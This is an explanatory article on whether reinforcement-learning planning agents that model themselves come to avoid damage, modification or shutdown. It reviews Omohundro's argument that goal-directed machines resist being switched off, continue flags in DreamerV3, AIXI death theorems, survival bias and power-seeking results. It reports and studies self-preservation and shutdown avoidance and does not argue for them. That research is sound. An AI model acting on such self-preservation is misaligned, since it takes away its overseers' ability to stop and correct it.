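# Do planning agents that simulate themselves come to avoid harm to themselves?

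## Planning agents, and what it means for one to simulate itself

A planning agent is a program or robot that predicts the results of an action before taking it. Chess programs have done this for decades, as do many newer robots and some agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A chess program simulates only the board, but a walking robot has to simulate its own legs, and a software assistant may have reason to simulate what happens after someone shuts down the server it runs on. AI safety researchers ask whether an agent that simulates itself will come to avoid harm to itself, because people need to be able to stop and correct the machines they build.

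Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

### A robot at a gap

ANYmal D is a four-legged walking robot with twelve powered joints. Fifty times a second, its controller reads a *state* and sends out an *action*. The state is 45 numbers, including the body's speed, the direction of gravity and the angle of every joint, and the action is twelve target positions, one for each joint (Singh, 2026, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*). The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state.

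After each action comes a *reward*, a single number that follows from a rule the designers wrote. The agent's task is to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 0, the less a distant reward counts. The *value* of an action is the return, averaged over possible outcomes, that the agent gets if it takes the action and then follows its policy. Some states are *terminal*, which means the agent stops acting and collects no further reward after reaching them.

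Suppose the robot stands in front of a gap in the floor. Reaching a goal on the far side gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. A jump reaches the goal on the second step, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A detour reaches it on the fifth step, so its value is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. Now suppose the jump ends in a fall, a terminal state, with probability p. The value of the jump drops to 9 × (1 − p). If p is 0.2, the jump is worth 7.2 and the robot still jumps. If p is 0.4, the jump is worth 5.4 and the robot takes the detour. The reward has no term for falling, so a fall lowers the jump's value only by cutting off the 10 that would have come later.

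If a technician instead picks up the fallen robot and carries it to the goal just as fast, the robot still gets the reward. It predicts a fall with the same probability as before, but the fall no longer lowers the value of jumping, so the robot jumps however large p is. An agent can therefore predict harm to itself without giving that prediction a negative value. Most of the confusion about self-protecting machines comes from treating the prediction and the negative value as the same thing.

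### Rollouts, and when an agent uses them

To evaluate the jump without jumping, the robot needs a *world model*, a learned or given model that predicts what follows from its actions. The model takes the current state and a candidate action and returns a predicted next state. The robot can then feed that prediction back into the model with another action, and repeat this to simulate further steps. One simulated sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *rollout*. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses *trajectory* only for a sequence from the real environment.

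The Robotic World Model, the system Singh audited, trains its policy on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, over which small errors can grow. Singh found that models trained to predict one step ahead were more accurate at one step than models trained on their own rollouts, but their error after two seconds was 2.6 times as large. Predicting a fall also depends on a separate network, which outputs the foot contacts and whether the episode has ended (usually called the continue flag). This network is trained only on true states, never on rollouts. Singh points out that its output determines whether a fall occurs in a rollout, even when that output is wrong.

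In decision-time planning, an agent runs its rollouts when it has to choose an action. It simulates several courses of action from its current state, takes the most promising one, and plans again from the next state. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as examples MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games, and PlaNet, which controls simulated bodies from camera images. In background planning, the agent uses rollouts to train a policy, then acts by applying that policy to its current state. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), Dreamer agents train their policies this way, entirely in imagined rollouts, and the third version handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

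This difference affects what an observer can conclude when an agent avoids harm. If a decision-time planner backs away from a ledge, its computations include a prediction of the fall, which an engineer can look for. A policy from background planning may back away just as reliably without such a prediction, because the predictions were made during training and what remains is closer to a habit. An agent with no explicit world model might still plan at decision time, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for such planning in agents of this kind.

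### What a rollout can contain of the agent

An agent's *self-model* is the part of its world model that represents the agent itself. It may cover the agent's body, its future decisions, or the process that runs it.

Engineers routinely give robots models of their own bodies. In *Terrain-Grounded Imagination*, Heyrman and Hutter (2026) trained a humanoid and a four-legged robot to cross stairs, gaps and stepping stones entirely in imagined rollouts. The simulator supplies the shape of the ground, so the world model learns only how the robot responds to it: the position and speed of the body and joints, and in one version the force on every part that touches something. Nearly everything it learns is therefore about the robot itself. If having a model of its own body were enough to make a robot cautious, these robots should be cautious. But in tests on 13 types of terrain, the humanoid fell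 more often than one trained in an ordinary simulator without a world model. This result shows no sign of extra care, though it is weak evidence because the comparison was mainly about training speed and both policies had the same walking task.

The reinforcement learning formalism also gives a reason not to expect much from body models alone. It usually counts legs and motors as part of the environment, since the agent cannot change them at will. Nothing in the 45 numbers marks a knee as the robot's own. The model predicts the knee the same way it would predict a loose stone, so any special concern for the knee has to come from the reward or some other valuation.

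Every simulated step in a rollout needs an action, so a rollout includes the agent's future decisions. Usually the current policy supplies the action, or a search procedure assumes the agent will take the best action the search can find. Both methods assume that the agent will keep choosing as it does now. An agent could instead predict its later choices, including those it would make after someone had changed its policy.

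Most agents have no model of the process that runs them, meaning their program, the computer underneath, the power supply and the off switch. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, observe that a typical simulated agent's senses and procedure for selecting actions sit outside the simulated world, so nothing that happens in that world can affect them. They list ways to change this: sensors that wear out, damage that disables a joint, events that directly alter the policy's parameters, and available computation that shrinks with the energy supply. An agent that models itself as part of the world it acts in is an *embedded agent*. Language models make this kind of modeling easier because their rollouts can be text. The *World Models* survey describes WebDreamer, which simulates the outcome of a click in words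 before clicking. A simulation in that format could also include the operator ending the session.

### Harm, and aversion before the harm comes

Harm to an agent can be damage, termination or modification, and each changes a rollout differently. A damaged agent can still act, but it can't reach some of the states it could have reached before, for example because a motor is weak. A terminated agent takes no further actions. A modified agent may act as capably as before, but under a different policy or for a different goal.

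An event can be one of these without being the others. A fall in training typically ends the episode but does no lasting damage, because the simulator resets the robot to a standing position. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent *mortal* only if it faces terminal states with no such reset. They define *vulnerability* as the extent to which changes in an agent's policy, sensors or actuators make a terminal state more likely.

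An agent shows *anticipatory aversion* when it values an action less because it predicts that harm to itself will follow, before any harm has occurred. An experimenter can detect this by changing only the predicted harm and measuring the action's value. In the example of the gap, a fall risk of 0.2 lowers the value of the jump from 9 to 7.2, which is aversion even though the robot still jumps. An observer who sees only the behaviour would miss it, and may just as easily mistake a detour for aversion when the robot took it because it was shorter. Outsiders can often see only behaviour, but where the values can be inspected, they are better evidence.

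None of this implies that the agent feels anything. The quantity is a number in a program. Christov-Moore and colleagues connect an agent's predictions about its own survival with affect, but the definition holds whether or not they are right.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Much of the expectation that machines will protect themselves comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection. He used the word to mean tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

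In a talk that March, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro makes the case with a chess robot whose goal is to play and win games. The robot can't play if it is switched off or taken apart. If it ranks actions by how well they serve its goal, it will rank those that let someone switch it off near the bottom and those that prevent this higher. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the logic.

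In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) applies the argument to all three harms: being unplugged, being physically damaged, and being made to value checkers as well, which would lead the robot to play less chess. He adds that such a robot might make copies of itself, after which losing any one copy would matter less. The robot protects itself so that it can keep playing chess. This is *instrumental avoidance*, in which an agent avoids harm because the harm would keep it from some other goal.

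The reasoning needs a goal that extends past the moment of switch-off, a model in which the switch exists, and some action that affects it. A robot whose goal covered only the present game would lose nothing if its operator unplugged it afterwards. The research project Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, challenged the second condition. The post argues that a chess program searches only chess positions and its goal has no meaning outside them, so no amount of computing power will lead it to a plan about power cables. This is correct for ordinary chess programs. But the post concedes that a program whose search did extend beyond the game could be expected to find Omohundro's tactics, so the dispute is about what the model contains. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for other weaknesses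 in the wider theory, which by then was also named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including self-referential contradictions and the messiness of human motivation.

### A strong hypothesis, a weak one, and the rivals to both

In Omohundro's account, self-modelling follows from having a goal, because a system that is trying to improve itself needs a careful model of itself. Under the strong hypothesis, self-simulation is enough by itself, so an agent whose rollouts include itself will come to avoid harm to itself whatever its reward is. Under the weak hypothesis, self-simulation lets an agent apply a valuation it already has to events further ahead. An agent that already loses something by falling can then turn away from the gap several steps early, without having to fall first.

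Christov-Moore and colleagues come close to the strong form of the claim. They write that being part of the world, and drifting toward terminal states unless one acts against the drift, "necessitate a homeostatic drive", a drive to keep oneself going. Their argument does not quite establish this, because they assume, citing Spinoza, that the drive to persist is the fundamental drive of any embodied agent, rather than deriving it from the agent's model of itself. Among the work they cite in support are agents whose objective is to keep as wide a variety of future states and actions open as possible. These agents avoid terminal states because such states offer no variety, so the avoidance comes from their objective. They also suggest that the conditions of embodiment may select for self-maintaining agents. Selection could produce avoidance, but it would act just as well on agents that simulate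 nothing. They grant that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown.

For an agent that does nothing but maximise expected return, the technician at the gap already refutes the strong form: the self-model is accurate, the harm costs nothing, and the arithmetic leaves no room for avoidance. Agents that have learned from data are less tidy, and may have picked up valuations that nobody wrote down. So the strong form remains worth testing on them, but an experiment that credits self-simulation has to exclude several other sources of avoidance, more than one of which may be at work in the same agent:

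- The sign of the ordinary reward. If every step pays, a longer episode pays more, and if every step costs, an early end is a saving.
- An explicit penalty. Heyrman and Hutter penalise hard impacts and knee contacts in their four-legged robot, and compute the penalties inside the rollout. If that robot treads gently, its designers asked for it.
- The usefulness of staying on, as with the chess robot.
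- Caution about the unfamiliar. A later version of the Robotic World Model runs five predictors side by side and subtracts their disagreement from the reward. This steers the policy away from states that the model predicts badly. Falls may be among those states, but so may a perfectly safe dance step.
- Imitation of human text. Language models learn from writing full of people, and fictional machines, who do not want to die. In *SurvAIval* (2026), a test of self-preservation in tool-using agents, one model's self-preserving episodes looked more like playing an assigned role than like protecting itself.

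## How a world model carries the agent's own ending into its plans

Many world models represent the agent's own ending with a continue flag, the predicted probability that the episode goes on after a given step. DreamerV3 is a good example of how this prediction can change behaviour because *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes every stage from observation to action, and the same design runs on simulated robots, mazes and the video game Minecraft.

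### From observation to action in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 has three parts, which learn at the same time from stored experience: a world model, a critic that estimates the return from a given state, and an actor, which is the policy. Training goes through these steps:

1. An encoder compresses the current observation, such as a camera image, into a short code called the latent state. A second network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far.
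2. The model updates the summary with the latest action and predicts the next latent state from it, without seeing the next observation.
3. Two small networks read the summary and the latent state. One predicts the reward and the other predicts the continue flag. The second learns from recorded episodes, where the flag is 1 as long as the episode goes on and 0 where it ends.
4. Starting from a state in the stored experience, the actor picks an action, the model predicts the result, the actor picks again, and so on for 16 states. (The paper's list of settings gives the horizon as 15, presumably because there are 15 steps between 16 states.)
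5. The critic learns to predict the return of these rollouts.
6. The actor learns to favour actions whose return was higher than the critic's estimate and to avoid those whose return was lower.

The return in the last two steps comes from this formula:

R_t = r_t + γc_t((1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1})

Here r_t is the predicted reward at step t, γ is the discount factor (0.997) and c_t is the continue flag. The bracket estimates everything that comes later by combining v_t, the critic's estimate, with R_{t+1}, the same formula applied one step further along the rollout. The setting λ (0.95) determines how much weight each gets. The last imagined state has no next step, so the critic's estimate is used for everything after it. An ending far beyond the sixteenth state can therefore still affect R_t if the critic has learned that states like the last imagined one tend to lead to it.

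### What a predicted ending costs

The continue flag multiplies everything in the formula except the current reward, so when c_t is 0, the formula reduces to R_t = r_t. A predicted ending removes all later value but adds no penalty of its own. In the same way, the robot at the gap lost only the reward on the far side if it fell. For a crash to lower R_t any further, the designers have to put a penalty into the reward.

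Suppose the bracket is worth 100. With c_t = 1, it contributes 0.997 × 100 = 99.7 to the return. If the model predicts a 10% chance that the episode ends here, c_t falls to 0.9 and the contribution falls by 9.97, to 89.73. This drop in the action's value is the simplest form of anticipatory aversion. Now suppose the bracket is worth −100 because the agent expects to keep losing points. The same prediction changes the contribution from −99.7 to −89.73, a gain of 9.97, so this agent will learn to prefer the risky action. Whether an agent learns to avoid or seek a predicted ending therefore depends on the sign of the return it expects from continuing.

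Small risks add up over a rollout, so a 1% chance of ending at each of 15 steps reduces the value of what comes after them to 86%. Because γ and c_t are multiplied together, a discount factor of 0.997 has the same effect as a 0.3% chance of ending at every step. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, use this equivalence for endings that a person causes, as when an uncomfortable passenger interrupts a self-driving car. Their agent learns the probability of an interruption and builds it into its discount factor. A planning agent can therefore account for being switched off in the same way as it accounts for a fall.

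The flag doesn't record why an episode ended. Hafner and colleagues started from a Minecraft environment that ended the episode when the player broke diamond ore, often before the player had picked up the diamond. They removed that rule. A continue predictor trained under that rule would have learned to output 0 for breaking the ore, just as it does for dying.

In Hafner and colleagues' version of Minecraft, an episode ends when the player dies or after 30 minutes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, loses 0.01 for each heart of health it loses and gains 0.01 for each heart it recovers. The game runs at 20 steps per second, so a milestone one minute away is 1,200 steps away, and discounting reduces its value to about 0.03. Losing all ten hearts carries a penalty of 0.1. Unless a milestone is fairly close, this penalty can outweigh the later rewards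 the agent would miss by dying. Hafner and colleagues did not investigate whether the health term helped, so any caution that DreamerV3 shows in Minecraft could come from the penalty, the continuation flag or both.

DreamerV3 plans in the background, so it makes none of these calculations when it acts, and any avoidance is already part of its policy. Deleting the continue predictor from a fully trained agent would not change its behaviour. If the agent had learned to avoid a ledge and someone then put a safety net under it, the agent would keep avoiding the ledge until new experience had changed the predictor and new rollouts had changed the policy.

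All this depends on the flag being right, and endings are hard to predict. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested world models for agents in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks. A model that kept learning during the agent's training predicted 99% of the commands the simulator rejected, but only 73–75% of the steps that ended an episode. A model that stayed fixed predicted about half of the endings, though the two models faced different situations because each agent's policy determined the states it visited. One likely reason endings are hard to predict is that an episode contains many ordinary steps and only one ending to learn from.

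### How Dreamer 4 handles endings

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game without playing it during training, though it did so in only 0.7% of test episodes. Its return formula is the same as DreamerV3's, and c_t again marks nonterminal states. But the paper describes networks that output actions, rewards and values, and none that predicts a continue flag.

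If the flag stays at 1 in imagination, death can still lower the return. A player who dies in Minecraft starts again with an empty inventory. A world model that has learned this from the recordings will generate a future in which the next task takes longer. Death is then a setback inside the episode, and how much it lowers the return depends on the predicted scenes that follow.

Two other changes make the source of any caution harder to trace. Dreamer 4's policy update uses only the sign of the difference between the return and the critic's estimate, so an action whose return falls 9.97 below the estimate counts the same as one that falls 0.01 below. The update also keeps the policy close to one that imitates human Minecraft players, who try not to walk into lava, so Dreamer 4 may have learned to avoid lava from them before it trained in imagination. Hafner and colleagues compared the agent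 before and after training in imagination, and the share of episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe rose from 17% to 29%. They measured success and speed, but death rates would be better evidence about avoidance.

### Planners that search before they act

A predicted ending can change a decision-time planner's next action. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) adds a termination predictor to a controller that uses model-predictive control, a common form of decision-time planning. A humanoid's episode typically ends when any part of its body other than the feet touches the floor.

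During training, the recorded endings show exactly where to cut off the later value. When the controller chooses an action, it has only noisy predictions, and a hard cut at each predicted fall would make the estimated values fluctuate. The controller therefore reduces the weight of later steps gradually as the predicted probability of termination accumulates. The effect is close to that of DreamerV3's flag, but it occurs when the controller chooses an action. An engineer could test whether the humanoid's caution depends on these predictions by overwriting the termination predictor so that it never predicts a fall, then checking whether the humanoid starts taking risks.

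MuZero has no continue flag. Before each move, it searches a tree of possible futures, using 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, was given the rules of the game and stopped searching where the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero's search gives terminal states no special treatment and can continue past them. Training treats these states as absorbing, so that the network learns to predict the same value however far the search continues. An accurate network gives the same result as a flag of 0, because nothing more can be won or lost after the ending, but an inaccurate one can add value from a future that the agent will never reach.

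In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues found such states in the search trees of trained MuZero models and saw their predicted values drift. They also trained a decoder to turn the model's internal states back into pictures of the game. The pictures got worse as the simulation went further ahead, especially in Atari games and beyond the five steps that MuZero simulates in training. In Breakout, where the player loses a life by missing the ball, the decoded pictures had no ball in them. The decoder may be at fault, since the agent still played well. But MuZero's training also does less than DreamerV3's to make the model represent everything on the screen. DreamerV3 learns largely by reconstructing its observations, while MuZero's model learns only from predicting rewards, values and policies, as *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*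 (2020) points out. MuZero's model therefore represents an ending only as far as the ending changes one of those.

MuZero also learns to act without searching. It trains its policy network on the results of its searches, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it played Atari games well even when it chose moves from that network alone. So an agent that searches before every move may still avoid a danger because its policy network has already learned to, and an observer would have to turn off the search to find out.

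### What a model adds to trial and error

A model-free agent can learn to avoid terminal states without predicting them. Its return has the same form, but the termination flag comes from what actually happened. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) uses both versions in one agent. Its critic first trains on recorded episodes, using G_t = r_{t+1} + γ(1 − d_{t+1})G_{t+1}, where d is 1 if the episode ended at that step. For imagined rollouts, a predictor supplies the probability that the episode ends. Training on recorded episodes alone can lower the value of states near a ledge, provided the agent has fallen off often enough.

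A world model can reduce the number of real falls an agent needs before it learns to avoid a ledge. Suppose a corridor of five steps leads to the ledge. A simple model-free agent, which updates the value of each state only from the state that follows, needs several trips before the loss from falling lowers the value of the corridor's first step. With a world model that has learned where the ledge is, a single rollout can carry the loss back to the start, and the actor can then practice in the corridor thousands of times in imagination without another real fall. More elaborate model-free methods narrow the gap by learning from longer stretches of experience and replaying old episodes.

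The experiments fit this account but don't test it directly. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with a model-free one and removed the search, then trained the agent on Ms. Pacman, a game in which ghosts kill the player. The changed agent learned much more slowly and ended with a far lower score. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 reached an average return of 9.1, against 5.1 to 7.1 for three model-free agents, though those agents also differed from it in many other ways. Both results are game scores, and an agent can score higher because it dies less or because it collects more before it dies. Separating the two would require a count of deaths.

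The other difference appears when the consequences of a harm change. Suppose a technician starts carrying the robot at the gap to the goal after each fall. Once its world model is updated, a decision-time planner would jump at the next opportunity. A Dreamer agent with the same updated model would first need more training in imagination, but no more falls. A model-free agent would have to fall and be carried to learn that a fall now leads to the goal, and this would rarely happen because it has learned not to jump. So a world model can make an agent quicker to stop avoiding a harm, as well as quicker to start.

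### Do general agents need world models?

The difference between agents with and without a world model may be smaller among very capable ones. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a world model encoded in its policy, even if no one built one in.

Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

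The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Say an outsider wants to know the probability p that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The outsider gives the agent a choice between two goals. In both it has to take action *a* in state *s* many times, but one goal requires that it end up in *s′* at most k times, and the other that it do so more than k times. The two goals require different first actions, so the agent's first move shows which one it has picked, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. The outsider then varies k and looks for the point where the choice switches, which gives an estimate of p. The error of this estimate is at most

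√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a fall with probability 0.2, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. For a fall with probability 0.01, the error is at most about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can meet their standard without having learned such rare transitions, so even a very capable agent's model may leave out rare accidents. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

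The theorem assumes that the world is finite with fixed probabilities, that the agent observes it completely, and that the agent doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act at random and to worlds they observe only in part, as long as the failure rate is below one half. Both versions also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state.

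That assumption excludes death, because an agent cannot leave an absorbing state or repeat a fatal action a hundred times to see how often it is fatal. In Cifuentes's proof for partly observed worlds, the successful agent moves almost entirely at random and relies on eventually returning to the right state, which works only if no step is fatal. If a fallen robot can get up, or if an automatic reset counts as part of the world, the theorem covers falls, but a fall is then no longer an ending. A version for fatal actions may still be possible, by offering the agent a choice between surviving the jump and winning a gamble with known odds, and finding the odds at which it switches. Neither paper proves such a result.

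The theorem extends only partly to a model of the agent itself. It covers the agent's body if the state includes the joints and motors. It doesn't cover the agent's future decisions, because the recovered model gives the result of each action but not which action the agent will choose. It covers the computer that runs the agent only if that computer is part of the state and the agent can come back after being switched off. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

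Even where the theorem applies, it gives no reason to expect self-protection. The worlds in both papers have no reward function. A general agent in this sense must be about as good at reaching the floor of the gap as at reaching the far side, whichever goal it is given. It must be able to predict the fall to do either.

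## Why an agent may avoid its ending, ignore it or seek it

The ending itself is worth 0, so an agent avoids a predicted ending if it expects a positive return from continuing and seeks it if it expects a negative one. In most reinforcement learning systems, this 0 is a default that nobody chose.

### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines this default in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected return. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but researchers use AIXI to prove how a very capable agent would behave.

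At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its model gives each possible percept a probability, but these probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. For example, if only two percepts can follow an action, the model might give them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and leave the remaining 0.2 unassigned.

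Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent dies. In this framework, an agent is a rule that turns a history of actions and percepts into the next action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again.

A more familiar way to represent death is an absorbing state with a fixed reward. Theorem 5 shows that the two representations are equivalent if that reward is 0. The proof takes any environment with missing probability and builds a second one with an extra "death percept". This percept gets the missing probability, carries a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it appears, while every other percept keeps its old probability. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities. The sums for the two environments differ only in terms whose reward is 0, so every policy has the same value in both, and an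 agent that maximises value behaves the same way in both.

AIXI can take its ending into account without an explicit representation of death, because its model only needs probabilities that sum to less than 1. This counts against the idea that an agent needs a detailed self-model to avoid its ending.

### When the agent avoids death and when it seeks it

The next two theorems concern a version of the agent that knows its environment exactly. (AIXI itself has to learn about its environment, and can become wrongly confident that it is safe.) If an action leads to certain death, no percept follows it, so every reward in its value is multiplied by a probability of 0, and the action is worth 0. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one action has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to choose between.

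A fatal action is worth 0. If rewards are never negative, any action with a nonzero value must be worth more than 0, so the agent will not take the fatal action when such an alternative exists (Theorem 7). If rewards are always negative, every action the agent might survive is worth less than 0, so it takes the fatal one (Theorem 8).

A designer can turn an agent that avoids its ending into one that seeks it by subtracting the same number from every reward. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step. Continuing forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and ending is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, the reward at each step becomes −1 and continuing is worth −100, while ending is still worth 0 because no reward follows it. But if the ending is an explicit state whose reward also falls by 2, the agent receives −2 per step forever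 after it ends, so ending is worth −200 and the agent prefers to continue.

| Reward per step | Continuing | Ending, if it stays at 0 | Ending, if its reward shifts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| −1 | −100 | 0 | −200 |

In the middle row, with the ending fixed at 0, the agent is indifferent, however well it predicts its death.

Martin and colleagues found this surprising because subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change how courses of action rank. If none of them can end, they all lose the same amount. An ending can change the ranking because the agent avoids any subtractions after it. They suggest that designers might use the range of rewards as a safety device.

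Both theorems cover only death that is certain and immediate, and only rewards that all have the same sign. In other cases, the agent has to compare the expected return from continuing with 0, as DreamerV3 does.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may just be a bad hypothesis that makes no further predictions. They therefore propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

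On this view, the agent considers every way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures, and values an action by the worst assignment. The *Choquet integral* calculates this value by extending the ordinary average to probabilities that don't add up to 1.

Assuming the worst about the missing probability changes nothing if rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the worst possible future then gives 0 at every step, as death does. But if rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst future gives −1 at every step. The missing probability, which was the best possible outcome when it meant death, becomes the worst. An agent that assumes the worst would therefore avoid the action that the agent of Theorem 8 takes. Subtracting a constant from every reward also no longer changes the agent's preferences, because it lowers the value of every future, including the worst, by the same amount.

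The ignorance view can also make an agent less careful. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but leaves half of the probability missing. Rewards count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on, so always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe one. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, since that is the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it, which is a serious mistake if the missing probability was in fact a chance of death.

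Wyeth and Hutter grant that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, but they leave open what to assume instead. Their version of AIXI also allows a third approach, in which the designer explicitly chooses a value for every history that ends instead of leaving it to a default.

### Survival bias and termination bias

AIXI cannot be built, but the same default affects real agents. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports it in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent from an expert's demonstrations. A discriminator network estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, so it learns to move like the expert.

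Researchers commonly calculated this reward as either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. Both formulas give higher rewards for better imitation. But once an episode ends, the reward is 0 from then on, which is the worst possible reward under the first formula and the best under the second.

Kostrikov and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example that has three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent moves from state 1 to state 2, goes back to state 1, returns to state 2 and only then moves to the goal. With the positive formula, the rewards are as follows:

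- The step from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the looping agent's. D is therefore 1/2, and the reward is about 0.30 (using logarithms to base 10).
- The step back to state 1 pays about 0, because the expert never takes it.
- The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the looping agent's. D is therefore 2/3, and the reward is about 0.48.

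With γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, so an agent that is supposed to copy the expert does better by going in circles. For the expert's route to be worth more, the reward for the first step would have to be about one-fiftieth of the reward for the last.

An agent may prolong an episode because every step gives a positive reward. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this *survival bias*. *Termination bias* is the opposite, where the agent ends the episode early because every step gives a negative reward. Even a perfect discriminator would not remove survival bias. Jena and colleagues consider one that gives the same reward for every expert move and nothing for any other move. An agent that loops just before the goal still collects more reward than one that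 finishes, as long as the discount factor γ is at least 0.618, and most systems use a γ close to 1.

Survival bias can look like caution. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. They left the discriminator untrained, so its output D was always 0.5 and every step gave the same positive reward. The agent had no demonstrations, no penalty for falling and no world model, but it still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Someone watching it keep its balance might think it was protecting its body, but it had only learned that longer episodes bring more reward.

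In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. With the positive formula, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by letting the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state. They gave the state its own marker, so the discriminator could estimate whether the expert would have entered it, as it did for any other move. With this change, the agent quickly learned the task.

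Jena and colleagues then tested agents on small grid-world tasks that can end in more than one way. In one, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In another, there are four doors and the agent has to open the red one, but opening any door ends the episode. In a third, it has to reach a goal without touching lava, and touching lava also ends the episode. The table shows how often each type of agent completed each task over 60 runs.

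| Reward | Empty room | Red door, then blue | Red door out of four | Past the lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 83% | 93% | 85% |
| The same negative reward for every move | 100% | 0% | 38% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the ending | 100% | 70% | 26% | 76% |
| Positive or negative, depending on the move | 100% | 91% | 97% | 97% |

The third row shows the effect of termination bias alone, because a reward that is the same for every move contains no information about the expert. In the empty room, the agent always reached the goal, since that was the only way to end the episode. In the task with the red and blue doors, it never succeeded, presumably because it went straight to the blue door.

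The fourth row shows a weakness in Kostrikov and colleagues' solution. Their method uses a single absorbing state for all endings, so an agent that opens the wrong door gets the same reward afterwards as one that opens the right door. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which may explain some of the poor results. DreamerV3's continue flag also treats all endings alike. An agent that assigns the same value to what follows every ending has no reason to prefer being switched off by its operator to falling down the stairs, unless the rewards just before those endings differ.

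### The argument from the number of options

Survival and termination bias arise because the ending is always worth 0, while other rewards can be higher or lower. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown whether rewards are positive or negative. In its model, shutdown is an absorbing state with its own reward, which the agent keeps collecting after it is off.

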